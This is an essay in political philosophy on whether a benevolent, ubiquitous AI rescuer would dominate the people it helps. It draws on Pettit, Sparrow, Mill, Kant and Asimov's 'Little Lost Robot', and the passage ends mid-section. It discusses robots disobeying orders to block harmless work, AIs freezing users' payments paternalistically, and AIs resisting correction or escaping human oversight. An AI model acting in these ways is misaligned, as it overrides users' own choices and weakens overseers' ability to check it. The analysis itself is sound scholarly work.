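# Benevolent AI and the liberty of the people it helps

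## Helping through institutions, and the AI that could help everyone directly

An always-present AI rescuer is an AI system, or many copies of one, that can notice need almost anywhere and act on it while giving up almost nothing. No system in use today fully fits this description. If such a system were well-meaning and competent, would it make the people it helped less free? Political philosophers asked much the same question about kind masters, rich patrons and welfare-state officials long before there were computers. Their answers depend on what freedom is and on why modern societies leave so much of the work of helping strangers to institutions.

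An early version of the AI case comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947, reprinted in *I, Robot*, 1950) takes place at Hyper Base, a research station where physicists are developing a space drive. Their work sometimes requires a man to stand briefly in a moderate gamma field, at a dose that does him no physical harm. But every robot on the base obeys the First Law of Robotics, which forbids it to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, so the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out. If the field is very weak, the robot succeeds, and work stops until the staff have cleared all the robots away. If the field is a little stronger, the radiation destroys the robot's brain before the robot reaches the man, and the base loses an expensive machine.

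The staff argue that a man can safely stay in the field for half an hour. The robots reply that he might forget and stay an hour. The staff then give strict orders to keep out, but the robots disobey because the Second Law, which requires obedience, gives way to the First. Finally, the government has the manufacturer secretly build a few robots with half of the First Law missing. These robots may not harm anyone, but nothing compels them to prevent harm.

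The robots accept the physics, but they will not let the technician risk making a mistake. A helper that counts this risk as a danger has a reason to step into nearly everything a person does. Altering the robots to stop them from interfering also weakens a duty that had been protecting people. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, points out that an altered robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

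### Why aid goes through institutions

A person who tried to live by the second half of the First Law would have no life of their own. Moral philosophers call this problem the demandingness objection and raise it mostly against act-consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Because so many people are poor, the theory seems to require anyone with money or time to keep giving until another gift would burden the giver as much as it helped others. Most people do not believe they are morally required to give that much.

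András Miklós and Attila Tanyi (2024), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, defend consequentialism by arguing that institutions should carry most of the burden of aid, while individuals mainly set up and maintain the institutions and otherwise live their own lives. This institutional division of moral labour reduces the burden on conscientious people, partly because taxation makes everyone contribute, so they need not make up for those who would give nothing. Institutions also coordinate aid, which stops well-meaning people from getting in each other's way when they attempt the same good deed.

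Giving can demand a person's attention as well as their money. A single request for a trivial sum does no harm, but a constant stream of them, each requiring a decision about how much to give and to whom, would keep a person from getting on with anything else. A monthly deduction from salary removes those decisions. People also find it easier to pay their share when they know that others must pay theirs. Miklós and Tanyi borrow from Bailey, an earlier consequentialist, the picture of people who can stand by their posts, whether a family or a project of their own, without having to rush off whenever someone is in need.

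The helper-side rationale, then, is that institutions keep duties of aid from consuming a person's life. Liam Murphy has argued that it is perverse to require people to build institutions that promote the good without also requiring them to promote it personally. Miklós and Tanyi answer in part that there are other good reasons for routing aid through institutions, such as coordination, so relief for the helper may be only a side effect. This is a sizeable concession, since if relief is a side effect, the arrangement would not become pointless just because a helper needed no relief.

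People who receive help, whether or not they asked for it, also have a stake in the arrangement. In *The Needs of Strangers*, the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff says the old-age pensioners on his street are "dependent on the state, not upon me, and we are both glad of it" (quoted in Merle Rubin's 1985 review for The Christian Science Monitor, *A voice for the weak and needy*). Ignatieff is glad because nobody will come to his door asking for help. The pensioners are presumably glad because they don't have to ask him, please him, thank him, or let him see what they spend the money on.

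A. Delafield Smith, a lawyer at the US Federal Security Agency, put the recipient's side in legal terms in *Community Prerogative and the Legal Rights and Freedom of the Individual* (1946), a paper for a conference of social workers. Smith wanted relief agencies to stop being benefactors, who give gratuities, and become "obligors", who must satisfy a legal claim. Agencies that thought of themselves as benefactors asked whether an applicant drank too much, owned luxuries, sat idle, fell behind on the rent or lived in an unsuitable home. Most of this conduct was legal, so administrators who threatened to withhold aid over it were enforcing a code of behaviour stricter than the law. Smith asked instead for a kind of security that "fortifies, but does not seek to govern, our wills".

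Private benefactors can control the people they help even more closely. Robert S. Taylor's *Donation without Domination* (2018) describes Pullman, Illinois, the company town that George Pullman built in the early 1880s. Pullman gave his workers good houses with indoor plumbing, smallpox vaccination, free schooling and a landscaped park, which most working-class families lacked at the time. He also banned alcohol, had workers' homes inspected for cleanliness, restricted speech, the press and worship, and kept rival charities out of town. Taylor thinks charity need not work this way where recipients can turn to someone else. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Taylor quotes, also accepts that the needy may be safe if there are so many willing benefactors that they depend on "none in particular".

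So the reason for helping through institutions, from the recipient's side, is that the person helped should depend on a public arrangement and not on a particular benefactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* surveys writers who favour public provision for basic needs on similar grounds, because people without it may come to depend on "the whims of voluntary charity".

Ignatieff also saw a drawback in the arrangement. Writing about the pensioners, he said the state's mediation "walls us off from each other", leaving neighbours responsible for one another but not answerable to one another. Still, he did not want to go back. In a later essay, *Citizenship and Moral Narcissism*, he insists that welfare "is about rights, not caring", and objects to a state where the caring professions decide what care people get. But he grants that "it's the council's job" became a standard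 excuse in Britain for ignoring vandalism, and even abandoned old people or abused children. An AI that attended to each pensioner individually might help close the distance between neighbours, but it could just as easily give them a better excuse for keeping it.

### A helper that does not tire

Most of the helper-side rationale for institutions rests on the scarcity of money, time, attention and good will. An AI that watches over a million people doesn't give up a career or family time to do so. A stream of small requests does not wear it down, because another copy can take the next one, and it needs no assurance that others are doing their part. Some of the case for institutions remains, because copies acting separately could undo each other's work and somebody has to pay for the computers. But these considerations affect how to organise the help and give little reason to withhold it.

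One reason to help people through institutions is to protect the recipients' independence, and that reason applies however easy it is for the helper to help. Pullman's workers would have been no more independent if he had been twice as rich. A relief applicant who hides the whisky before the caseworker visits would be no freer if the caseworker never got tired. A pension frees an old man from needing his neighbour's favour, but an AI rescuer could make him depend on a particular benefactor's favour again, even if the AI were far more capable than the neighbour. An AI that a public body ran under public rules might itself count as an institution. Whether it protected recipients' independence would then depend largely on which features of institutions provide that protection.

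Human benefactors have limits that happen to protect the people they help. They are confined to particular places, so people can get away from them. A Pullman worker who wanted a drink could in principle walk to the next town, and the staff of Hyper Base could at least clear the robots out of the area. People could not get away from a rescuer that was always present. Human benefactors also don't know most of what goes on. Pullman needed inspectors to find out how his tenants kept house, whereas a system with access to someone's messages and bank account already has the information. Better information could also benefit the people being helped. Asimov's robots interfered so much because they could not tell which men would forget the time, and a better-informed rescuer would drag fewer people out of harmless places. But it would also know which appeal was most likely to move each person, and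 people could keep less private from it.

Scale is another problem. A patron's foolish idea about how people should live harms one town, but copies of a single AI model would apply the same idea everywhere at once. A recipient who looked for a different helper might find only another copy, and so would be far from depending on no helper in particular. AI could also meddle more persistently than people, who get tired. An aunt who disapproves of her nephew's diet eventually gives up, but a system that detects forty small risks in his day can act on all forty. Miklós and Tanyi's point about attention applies here with the parties reversed. A stream of trivial interventions could crowd the life of the person helped, much as a stream of requests would crowd the helper's.

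### The blocked transfer

Suppose a man is about to send his savings to someone he met online a month ago, and an AI has strong evidence that the account belongs to a swindler. The AI could block the transfer. Whether blocking it would make him less free depends on what freedom means, and the main theories disagree.

In the non-interference view of freedom, a person is free to the extent that nobody actually obstructs their choices. Isaiah Berlin called this "negative" liberty and associated it with Hobbes, Bentham and Mill. By this measure, the man loses some freedom if the AI blocks the payment and none if it only watches. The swindler complicates this comparison, because lying to people also interferes with them, and the man's choice was arguably not free to begin with.

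The republican view, named for a tradition going back to Rome and not for the American party, defines freedom as non-domination. Pettit has done most to develop it. On this view, a person is free only if nobody dominates them. Someone is dominated when another has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power, even if it is never used. The man therefore loses freedom before the AI does anything. Even if it lets every payment through for the rest of his life, he spends his own money only with its permission.

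The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism gives the standard illustration, a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. Anyone who measures freedom by counting interferences must conclude that these slaves are fairly free, and that a slave who learns to keep the master in a good mood becomes freer. Republicans find both conclusions absurd. A man who learned to word his payments so that the AI would not stop them would be in something like that slave's position, though it is disputed how far the comparison holds for an AI that really is benevolent.

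Paternalism means treating someone in a way that overrides or bypasses their judgement for their own good, and a person can suffer it on either account of freedom. Gerald Dworkin's analysis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. Blocking the man's payment without his consent, only to protect him, meets all three. If he told the AI last year to stop any payment of this size, the second condition is not met. If his bank stops the payment because the bank would have to cover the loss, the third condition is not met.

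Dworkin's further distinctions separate cases that look alike on a screen. Soft paternalism permits interference only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. Mill's example is a traveller about to step onto a damaged bridge, whom we may hold back if we have no other way to warn him, but must release once he understands the danger. A soft paternalist would let the AI delay the payment until the man had seen the evidence about the account, but it would then have to let the payment through if he still wanted to send it. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which allows correcting a person's choice of means, from strong paternalism, which allows overruling his ends. If the man wants a safe return and has mistaken a fraud for an investment, the AI would be correcting his means. If he knows that the money is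 going on a reckless adventure and thinks the adventure worth it, only a strong paternalist would block the payment.

Designers of AI systems now face this choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that supports human flourishing, asks when a system may resist what a user says they want for their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good: the user, a community, a company or a democratic body. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, Alex John London and Hoda Heidari (2023) define meaningful help as making people better able to advance their own life plans while upholding their basic rights. They count unjustified paternalism and domination as two different ways of falling short of it. An AI that could freeze the man's account at will might dominate him even if it only ever gave him warnings and so never treated him paternalistically. If a friend snatched the phone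 from his hand one evening, that would be paternalistic, but the friend would hold no lasting power over him.

A person's control over their life is the degree to which what happens to them depends on what they choose. It can shrink even when nobody obstructs their choices. Suppose the AI lets the man's payment to the swindler go through and recovers the money overnight. He did what he set out to do, but by morning his savings are the same as if he had never paid. He would probably be grateful for one such rescue. If the same thing happened with his health, his job and his quarrels with his brother, very little in his life would depend on his decisions. A warning would instead increase his control, because once he knows whose account it is, he can choose whether to keep his savings in a way he could not while he believed the swindler.

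## The case that a benevolent rescuer dominates the people it protects

Republicans hold that the man with the savings is less free as soon as the AI can stop his payments, even if it never does. Whether this is true of a kind and well-informed helper depends largely on one word in Pettit's definition of domination, and he has changed what he means by it.

### Pettit's three conditions

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. He later changed the word "arbitrary".

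According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), an agent interferes with a choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. An AI that froze the man's payment would remove an option. If it charged him a heavy fee for payments it thought unwise, it would replace one. If it falsely told him that the bank was closed, it would misrepresent one, so an AI with no control over his money could still interfere with how he spent it.

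The agent must have this capacity now. Pettit distinguishes holding a power from possibly gaining it later. The possibility is only a risk of domination, and should worry people to the extent that it is likely. A chatbot without access to the man's bank has no power to freeze his account, even if next year's version will have it. The agent must also know about its power. An AI that looks for people it can rescue would have to know what it can do, so it would seldom fall outside the definition for lack of this knowledge.

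Republicans call the choices that matter most basic liberties. These include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving home and making contracts. Pettit accepts that people can do without protection against trivial penalties, so a rescuer that could only dim the lights at bedtime would be just a nuisance. But people mostly come to harm through how they spend money, whom they trust, where they go and how they treat their bodies, so a power to keep them from harm would almost inevitably be a power over their basic liberties.

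Domination also comes in degrees. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) says it varies with, among other things, how long the power lasts, how heavily its holder can penalise a choice, and how much difficulty or danger the holder would face in using it. A mugger has power over a stranger for a few minutes and risks arrest. An always-present AI rescuer would have power over a recipient for life and could use it with almost no difficulty or danger to itself.

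### What makes a power arbitrary

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of arbitrary interference. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it "without reference to the interests, or the opinions, of those affected" and nothing forces the agent to track what those people's interests require "according to their own judgements". On this definition, a government could tax and imprison people without dominating them if something made it follow their interests. Pettit thought people's ability to contest the government's decisions might do this.

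Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" by the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012). A power to interfere in someone's choices now counts as domination unless the holder can use it only on that person's terms. Simpson gives the example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend makes him wait, the friend interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because the man set the rule. If the friend made him wait the same twenty-four hours out of concern for his liver, without any such instruction, the friend would dominate him.

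Pettit still uses the older word, "arbitrary", but in the 2026 paper he explains it as "unchecked". He adds that people often confuse an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. A judge who answered to nobody would hold an arbitrary power even if all their rulings were fair.

The change matters a good deal for an AI that tracks people's interests perfectly. Under the 1997 wording, such an AI has a respectable defence if its designers built it so that it is forced to track the man's interests as he himself sees them. The defence fails under the 2012 wording because the man does not set the terms on which the AI acts, even if all its judgements about him are correct. Likewise, the drinker does not set the terms when a friend holds back the key out of kindness.

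This makes the later definition very demanding. Under it, making an AI wiser or kinder does not by itself make the people it helps freer. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to prefer the earlier wording, though that wording allows a confident rescuer less than it first seems to. It judged people's interests by their own view of them, so an AI that overruled the man because it knew better would have failed that version too.

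### The kind master and the eyeball test

Pettit argues that a power can reduce people's freedom even if nobody uses it. He builds on Berlin's objection to a view Pettit finds in Hobbes, that a person is unfree only when something prevents them from doing what they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. He concluded that a free person needs every door to be open, including the doors they don't want to go through.

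Pettit imagines a set of open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. People who walk through do so because the doorkeeper lets them. They can improve their chances by keeping the doorkeeper friendly, but Pettit thinks this doesn't make them free, just as prisoners don't become free by coming to like prison food. An ancient example is a slave with a kindly master, a relationship the Romans called *dominatio*. Pettit's modern examples are a husband whose legal powers his wife does not share and an employer who can dismiss staff at will. Both may behave impeccably, and may even wish they did not have this power, but the wife and the staff still depend on their continued goodwill. People would likewise depend on the goodwill of an AI that had power over them, even if it sincerely disliked having that power.

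Nobody can be secure against every conceivable interference, so Pettit needs a standard for how much security is enough. Under his eyeball test, people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on the reasons people have rather than how they feel, so a timid person can pass it, while a slave fails it even if he is defiant. It also allows a good deal of inequality, since a neighbour can own a yacht without giving anyone reason to defer to him.

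Sparrow applies the test to very powerful AI. He doubts that looking into its security cameras would reassure anyone that it regarded them as an equal, and he expects people to try to please it, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. This prediction fits a moody AI better than a benevolent one. Flattery would have no effect on an AI that had no vanity and took no offence, and people would soon learn to stop flattering it.

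People protected by a benevolent AI still have reason to defer to its opinions about risk. A man who knows that the AI may freeze any payment it finds reckless has reason to avoid companions it distrusts and to give up some plans before it notices them. People already adapt to much weaker systems. Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. The advertising system is not hostile to him and has not stopped him from doing anything, but he changes his behaviour because of what it might do.

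Sparrow also treats the test mainly as a guide to whether people feel dominated, on the assumption that their feelings are usually accurate. That assumption is doubtful for a discreet rescuer, because an AI that hardly ever showed itself might leave the people it helps feeling entirely at ease. Pettit says that a person may learn only afterwards that somebody had power over them, and that they were still less free in the meantime.

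### The power to withhold help

A rescuer that never stopped anyone might still control what people need, such as medicine, money or flood warnings. Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, argues in a passage Taylor quotes that such control is enough for domination. People cannot treat their basic needs as optional, so if they cannot meet those needs themselves, anyone who can supply or withhold the means at will dominates them.

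Pettit reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In the 1997 book he imagines someone who desperately needs a rich benefactor's help. That person, he writes, will not complain about "arbitrary, perhaps petty, forms of interference" and will try to "placate them at any cost". The benefactor gains a power to interfere because the person in need is afraid to object. An AI that asked nothing of its recipients and did not meddle in their lives would have little use for such a power, so Pettit's argument applies to it less than Lovett's does. On Lovett's view the AI would dominate them simply because it could stop helping whenever it chose.

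Pettit's 2026 paper does not count deference as domination when it comes only from a wish to win someone's affection or patronage. So a painter is not unfree just because he flatters a collector, though a diabetic who has to flatter the only person with insulin plausibly is. London and Heidari observe that once people rely on an AI for tasks critical to their freedom or well-being, that reliance makes them vulnerable to its faults. An optional helper can become a necessary one in this way over time, particularly if the clinics, neighbours and relatives who used to help have lost the habit.

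An obvious remedy is to build an AI that cannot withhold help. Asimov's unmodified robots were like this, so people at Hyper Base did not need to win their favor, but they could not refuse to be rescued either. Pettit remarks in his 2024 chapter that an ordinary offer adds an option because the person can turn it down, whereas an offer that nobody can reject reduces freedom in the same way as a penalty, "however welcome" it is. Giving a rescuer discretion over whether to help puts recipients at its mercy, but removing that discretion may take away their option of going without help. An AI that had to help when asked and stop when told would avoid both problems, at least for people able to give those instructions.

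### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

Sparrow criticises the research programme of making a future superintelligent AI friendly, meaning that it would still care about human interests after it had become far more capable than any human. He illustrates what success would look like with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. His argument runs roughly as follows.

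1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. A power to interfere stops being arbitrary only when the people who live under it can check it, which means contesting its decisions and, in the last resort, removing whoever holds it.
3. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to check or remove it.
4. Benevolence, consultation and a guarantee of lasting friendliness would all leave people unable to check or remove the AI.
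5. Therefore even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, and they would be unfree.

Sparrow spends most of his effort on the fourth step. A benevolent AI might interfere only when doing so was good for people, but so might a benevolent dictator, whose subjects can act as they wish only because he allows it. An AI might instead ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to its citizens, and they have to be able to remove it if its answers don't convince them. A consultative AI would listen, but people couldn't remove it. A guarantee that an AI would never want to harm anyone wouldn't be enough either, because the AI would still be able to harm people if it did want to.

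Given the republican definition, this part of the argument is strong. The riskiest step is the claim that nobody could check the AI. Sparrow takes this claim from the literature on superintelligence, where he calls it an "article of faith", and he says he struggles to form a view on whether such machines are coming. An always-present AI rescuer need not be superintelligent. A fraud-detection system that watches every account in a country would fit much of the description, but a regulator could presumably order the banks to turn it off.

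Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that the difficulty could start earlier. Rost considers a highly capable AI that governs one defined field under a constitution that lets human institutions override, suspend or dissolve it. He argues that a formal power to override the AI is of little use if nobody is able to exercise it in practice. He compares the AI with an independent central bank. Legislators with staff economists can see whether the bank met its inflation target, question its governors and replace them, and if one of these checks is weak, the others may hold. With a sufficiently capable AI, all the checks would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves, and would fail together if the overseers lost that ability.

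A regulator who reviewed the payments the rescuer blocked would face a mild form of this problem. To judge whether the AI had been right, the regulator would have to know what would have happened to the money, and the AI might hold most of the evidence. Switching the rescuer off would also harm the people who depend on it, no matter how intelligent it is. If a million people rely on it for their medication, a minister who is entitled to turn it off may never dare to.

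When nobody uses a working override, it can be hard to tell why. People may leave it alone because they understand what the AI does and approve, or because the AI has managed what they know. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI, says the republican question about an unused veto is who is responsible for its disuse. The paper also points out that an AI that aims only at people's welfare has no reason of its own to care whether they keep an informed say.

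Rost is less confident than Sparrow. He thinks Pettit developed the idea of contesting power to apply between parties with roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest an agent far more capable than its challengers. The usual republican cures, such as narrowing a mandate or replacing officials, do not reduce a capability gap. He suggests that several AI systems with different objectives might check one another, though the people being helped would then need some assurance that the systems did not all serve the same owner.

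Sparrow concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". The philosopher Morgan Luck disputes that judgement.

### An AI that could not turn against people

Sparrow says people could keep their freedom only if the AI *could not* act against human interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. He sharply distinguishes such an AI from one that could want to but never will.

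Pettit's work gives the line some support. In passages that Simpson collects, Pettit says that a person who thinks it wrong to interfere with others can still dominate them, since people sometimes do what they think is wrong. Only a check that removes the option of interfering prevents domination. Usually the check has to come from outside, but Pettit allows for an internal one if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A master who physically could not bring himself to hit anyone would, to that extent, have lost the power to do so, and so would an AI with an equally disabling aversion.

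It is hard to say whether a trained AI's aversion to harming people would be more like a phobia or a moral conviction, and it may be partly both. Pettit says that how much an agent dominates others depends partly on how congenial it finds intrusion. This fits a little awkwardly with his insistence that goodwill is no protection, but it suggests that an AI deeply reluctant to intrude would dominate people less than one without that reluctance.

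The larger problem with Sparrow's exception is that an AI that cannot act against the man's interests can still block his transfer. It may even have to, if keeping his savings is in his interest. The First Law had the same effect on Asimov's robots at Hyper Base. Sparrow's exception would make sense under the 1997 definition, which he quotes, because the AI's design would force it to track people's interests. It does not meet the 2012 definition, which requires people to control the interference. It also conflicts with Sparrow's earlier claim in the same paper that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. To meet that requirement, the AI would have to be unable to interfere except on terms that the people affected had set and could change.

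Sparrow himself questions the exception. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he worries that an AI with fixed motivations would keep a fixed idea of people's interests even as those interests changed. He also wonders whether a machine with hardwired limits on what it can desire would be an agent, or "genuinely" intelligent.

On this last point he is probably too cautious. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of them. An agent in this sense need not be able to want just anything, and a woman who cannot bring herself to touch a spider is still an agent. Pettit's own example of a limited agent is a team of lifesavers whom a council hires to watch a beach at weekends. They have ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer getting cramp or a current dragging someone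 towards rocks. They don't devise new plans for new situations, but the team is still an agent and can therefore dominate. Pettit says they would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

The lifesavers also suggest a better design than the one Sparrow considers. A limit on their authority keeps them from running the beach. Anyone can observe that limit, and the council can enforce it, without knowing whether the lifesavers could ever come to want more authority.

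### Who dominates: the AI or the company behind it

Some writers conclude that an AI cannot dominate anybody, because only agents can dominate and an AI is not an agent. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will or intentions, so handing some decisions to them could reduce domination. A loan algorithm, for example, does not reject an applicant out of dislike or hunger. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the bank officials who use the algorithm, because otherwise it may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

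This condition matters because a company that can retrain the rescuer plainly meets Pettit's definition, whatever the rescuer is. The company can change what the AI treats as a danger, instruct it to freeze payments to a rival, or withdraw it from a country, and it knows that it can. Its power is unchecked unless the law or the recipients can stop it, and the choices at stake are basic liberties. Hamilton's own case against advertising and social media systems rests mostly on this kind of power. He argues that the companies behind them operate across borders and change their products quickly, so national authorities struggle to hold them to account.

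The AI itself, and not only the company behind it, could dominate the people it helps. Pettit defines an agent by how it functions, and a system meets his standard if it notices people in trouble, works out what to do in situations nobody foresaw and then does it. Such a system is a more capable agent than his lifesavers. Republicans also accept that a dominator need not be human. Niko Kolodny, a critic of the theory, complains that it places "no restriction on the sort of will that can dominate", and Pettit accepts that corporations and states can do it. Some philosophers will think a will requires more than this, perhaps consciousness. Pettit's definition of an agent will not persuade them, and they will see only the company as a possible dominator.

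On the broader view, a company and its AI can both dominate the same recipient at once. A Roman landowner might put an overseer in charge of his estate and keep the power to dismiss him at any time. The landowner had a check on the overseer, but the slaves had no check on either man. Similarly, a company's ability to correct its AI protects recipients from some of the AI's mistakes without giving them any control. The company holds most of the power over recipients as long as the AI readily accepts correction, but that power would pass to the AI if it learned to resist. Safety researchers have good reasons to want AI that accepts correction, but the recipients' freedom also depends on who gives the corrections and whether recipients have any check on them.

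The case is more complicated if AI systems can themselves be dominated. *The Veto Variable* notes that a human veto which people may use at any time and for any reason is a textbook case of arbitrary power over the AI. If freedom as non-domination protected AIs too, the arrangement that kept people free would wrong the AI. The paper leaves that problem open.

### Applying the conditions to the blocked transfer

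How the man spends his savings is part of managing his own affairs, so it is a basic liberty. Whether the AI dominates him depends on what it can do about the payment and who sets the terms.

If the AI can freeze the man's payment whenever it thinks best, it dominates him even if it is right about the swindler, and the company that trains it probably dominates him too. If it can only send him warnings, it has no power over the money. But Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, and an AI that supplies most of what the man knows about his bank, his correspondent and the risk of fraud could easily steer him by exaggerating. A warning leaves him free in the republican sense only if something keeps the AI honest, such as an independent source he can consult.

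The man might also have told the AI last spring to hold any payment above a certain sum for a day. When the AI holds a payment, it interferes with him, but he controls the interference, as the drinker does in the cabinet key example. His control depends on being able to withdraw the instruction at a day's notice. If the company can quietly make the one-day hold indefinite, he no longer sets the terms and is back under the company's power.

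Republicans would oppose the swindler, who interferes with the man's choice by misrepresenting his options. They want the law to protect people from that kind of private power, and they could welcome an AI's help on terms the man could enforce. Without such terms, he escapes the swindler's power over one payment, which lasts as long as he believes the lie, but falls under the AI's power over all his payments, which lasts as long as he has the account. On most of Pettit's measures, the AI's power reduces his freedom more, although the swindler would have taken his savings.

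## The case that help must follow the wishes of the person helped

Republicans object to someone holding power over others, however it is used, while other philosophers object to helping people without regard to what they want. A friend who once snatches the phone from the man with the savings holds no lasting power over him, so a republican would have little objection, but Kant and Mill would both ask whether the man wanted to be stopped. An AI that could freeze every account in the country would alarm Pettit even if it never touched one without asking its owner, though asking might be enough to satisfy Mill.

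People have often defended this view by pointing out how badly outsiders judge what is good for someone else. That defence may not apply to an AI that judges well, so it matters which arguments depend on the helper being wrong.

### Kant on forcing a gift

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant wrote that one person cannot do good to another by "forcing a gift upon him" that fits the giver's own idea of happiness. The giver can benefit him only according to the recipient's idea of happiness (6:454 in the standard numbering of Kant's works). Kant made exceptions for young children and the insane.

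Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, connect this with Kant's view that everyone has a duty to pursue two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness. One adult cannot perfect another, because a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends by his own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for him. Others can promote his happiness, however, which for Kant depends on the career, attachments and pastimes he has chosen. Baron and Fahmy think the duty to help extends well beyond emergencies, to assistance with personal projects. An AI that adopted this duty could help people in many ways, but it would be helping them carry out their own plans.

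Kant also held that a helper need not promote immoral ends, and may refuse people things that the helper doesn't expect to make them happy, as long as they have no right to demand those things (6:388). An AI assistant that distrusted the man's online friend could therefore decline to help him write her a love letter, but it could not withhold his savings on the same ground, because the savings are his.

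Kant says that it is up to other people to decide what belongs to their happiness. Baron and Fahmy find him obscure about what happiness is, since he sometimes defines it as the satisfaction of a person's inclinations and sometimes as a lasting satisfaction with one's state. On either definition, an AI might know more about the man's happiness than he does. But on Kant's view it should still wait for the man to decide, even if it can predict his decision well.

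This protects the man's ends better than it protects his choice of means. If he wants a companion and a comfortable old age, the swindler will give him neither, and an AI that blocked the payment would arguably serve his idea of happiness and not its own. The passage at 6:454 does not clearly rule this out, and a Kantian who wanted to do so would do better to rely on the duty to respect other people. Kant leaves less latitude in that duty than in the duty to help, and Baron and Fahmy say that nobody may break a strict duty for a looser one.

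Kant's remarks about rich benefactors apply well to an AI. He says that a benefactor whose help "costs him no sacrifice" should hardly regard it as meritorious. The benefactor should also avoid seeming to put the recipient in his debt, since that humbles people in their own eyes, and should preferably help in complete secrecy (6:453). An AI could easily help in secret, but secrecy is more appropriate for leaving a sack of coal on a doorstep than for changing somebody's bank account. A recipient who never learns of the help cannot object to it, so a helper will sometimes have to choose between sparing people's pride and following their wishes.

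### What Mill's bridge allows

The unsafe bridge passage in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows less interference than people often suppose. If a traveller is about to cross the bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks that seizing him does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and he does not want to fall into the river. But this holds only when the harm is certain. When there is only a danger of harm, only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

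Mill allows seizing a person only when the danger is certain and there is no time to warn them. A capable AI might be certain that a bridge was about to fail when a passer-by would only have been worried, which would give it more occasions to seize people. But it could also warn a traveller almost anywhere, through a phone or an earpiece, which would give it fewer. The faster warnings should matter more, because both conditions must be met. The remaining cases would mostly be ones that unfold in seconds, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a lorry.

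A bank transfer differs from those cases because the AI has time to show the man what it knows about the account. He might answer that he is seventy-four and lonely, and that a one-in-fifty chance that the woman is real is worth the money to him. The AI can correct his arithmetic if the chance is really one in five thousand, but it can't use facts about the account to determine what such a chance is worth to him.

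In *On Liberty*, Mill says the strongest argument against interfering with purely personal conduct is that the public will probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. The public has to rely on general presumptions, which people who see a life only from outside easily misapply. Mill argues that even the most ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and have a much greater interest in how their own lives go.

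The argument that outsiders know and care too little about a person's life to overrule his wishes is weakest against a good AI. A system that has read twenty years of a man's messages and bank statements sees more of his life than an outsider usually does, and a benevolent one cares how his life goes. The argument keeps some force because the AI knows what he wrote better than what he felt, and because copies of one model may apply the same presumption to millions of people. But this objection depends on the AI making mistakes, so it weakens as the AI makes fewer of them.

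Mill's argument for individuality in *On Liberty* applies even when nobody makes a mistake. He concedes that a person might be guided along a good path and "kept out of harm's way" without using his own judgement, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. People exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices, he says, and these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted men and women of his own day for them.

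That argument holds even if the rescuer never makes a mistake, but it is stronger against frequent rescues than against a single one. The man would hardly lose his judgement because an AI stopped one payment. Mill's comparison with muscles is also a factual claim about people, and it could turn out to be true of only some kinds of choice.

Mill held that other people may offer a person considerations to aid his judgement, and even press them on him, provided that he remains the final judge. So Mill would let the AI warn the man unasked, and probably more than once.

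### Choices that are not really the person's own

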